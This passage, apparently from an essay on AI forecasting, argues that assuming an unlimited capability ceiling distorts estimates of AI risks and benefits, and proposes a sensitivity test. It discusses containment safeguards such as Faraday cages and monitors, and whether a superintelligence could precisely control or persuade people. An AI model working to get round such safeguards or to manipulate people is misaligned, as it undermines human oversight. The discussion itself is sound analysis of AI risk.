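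Wulfsohn is describing only his own experience, and he says he has no evidence that the idea has led the field as a whole into bad decisions. One reader replied that most people working on the risk of extinction from AI don't believe in an extreme version of the scenario. Wulfsohn acknowledges that the idea attracts people to the subject, himself included, but he worries that it strikes many others as bizarre, which could make it harder to get public and government support. The effect on priorities is a serious problem if it leaves nobody working on the more likely cases.

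Another danger of forecasting an unbounded machine is that people would have no reason to install safeguards, since no lock, monitor or legal limit can hold a machine that can do anything. But with the illustrative probabilities used earlier, a safeguard that could hold any moderately superhuman machine would work in half of all cases, even if every machine reached its ceiling. Most machines would presumably spend some time below their ceilings, and the safeguard would help then too.

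Yudkowsky avoids this mistake. He wants to rely first on the AI's design, but also to have fallback measures in case the design fails, chosen for an AI with "realistic amounts of power". One example is putting the computer in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. This would be pointless against an omnipotent machine but could well stop a very capable one from communicating.

Heninger and Johnson suggest a limit that might help people keep control. Parts of the brain can behave chaotically, so some human behaviour may be impossible to predict in detail, which might make it harder for a superintelligence to control a person precisely for a long time. They say it isn't yet known whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also show that an AI doesn't need precise predictions to be persuasive. Relying on this limit alone would be reckless, but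 a forecast that assumes unlimited power would leave it out entirely.

Assuming a high ceiling also inflates the promised benefits of AI. When people are deciding how much to rely on AI, overestimating it is worse than underestimating it. A government that cut medical research because it expected AI to cure everything would do great harm if AI's ceiling in medicine turned out to be low. The cautious assumption here is a low ceiling, just as the insurance company plans for early deaths when it sells life insurance. Anyone who assumes a high ceiling for both risks and benefits is treating it as a forecast, and should be ready to give a probability for it.

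### When the ceiling can be left out

Nordhaus describes a test that forecasters can use. Planners deciding how far from a geological fault to allow buildings might first plan for earthquakes that have at least a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and settle on 100 metres. They would then repeat the analysis for rarer and larger earthquakes. They can ignore the rarer ones if the distance hardly changes, but not if it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000.

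A forecaster can likewise run the same forecast with a low, a middling and a high ceiling. If the choice of ceiling changes the answer less than the other uncertainties do, the forecaster can safely leave the ceiling out. In the illustrative forecast, a ceiling lowers the chance of the easier feat from 60 to 51 per cent. Those 9 points are a minor correction if the forecaster's estimate for growth could reasonably be between 40 and 80 per cent. For the harder feat, the chance falls from 60 to 30 per cent, which is too large a change to leave out.

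Ignoring the ceiling is safest when the predicted feat is close to what machines can already do, as with most bookkeeping. It can also be safe when the forecast only gives a date from a hyperbolic model, because the height of the ceiling hardly affects when growth ends. A forecast that AI will end ageing by 2045 cannot safely ignore the ceiling, because a limit on what medicine can do might rule it out.
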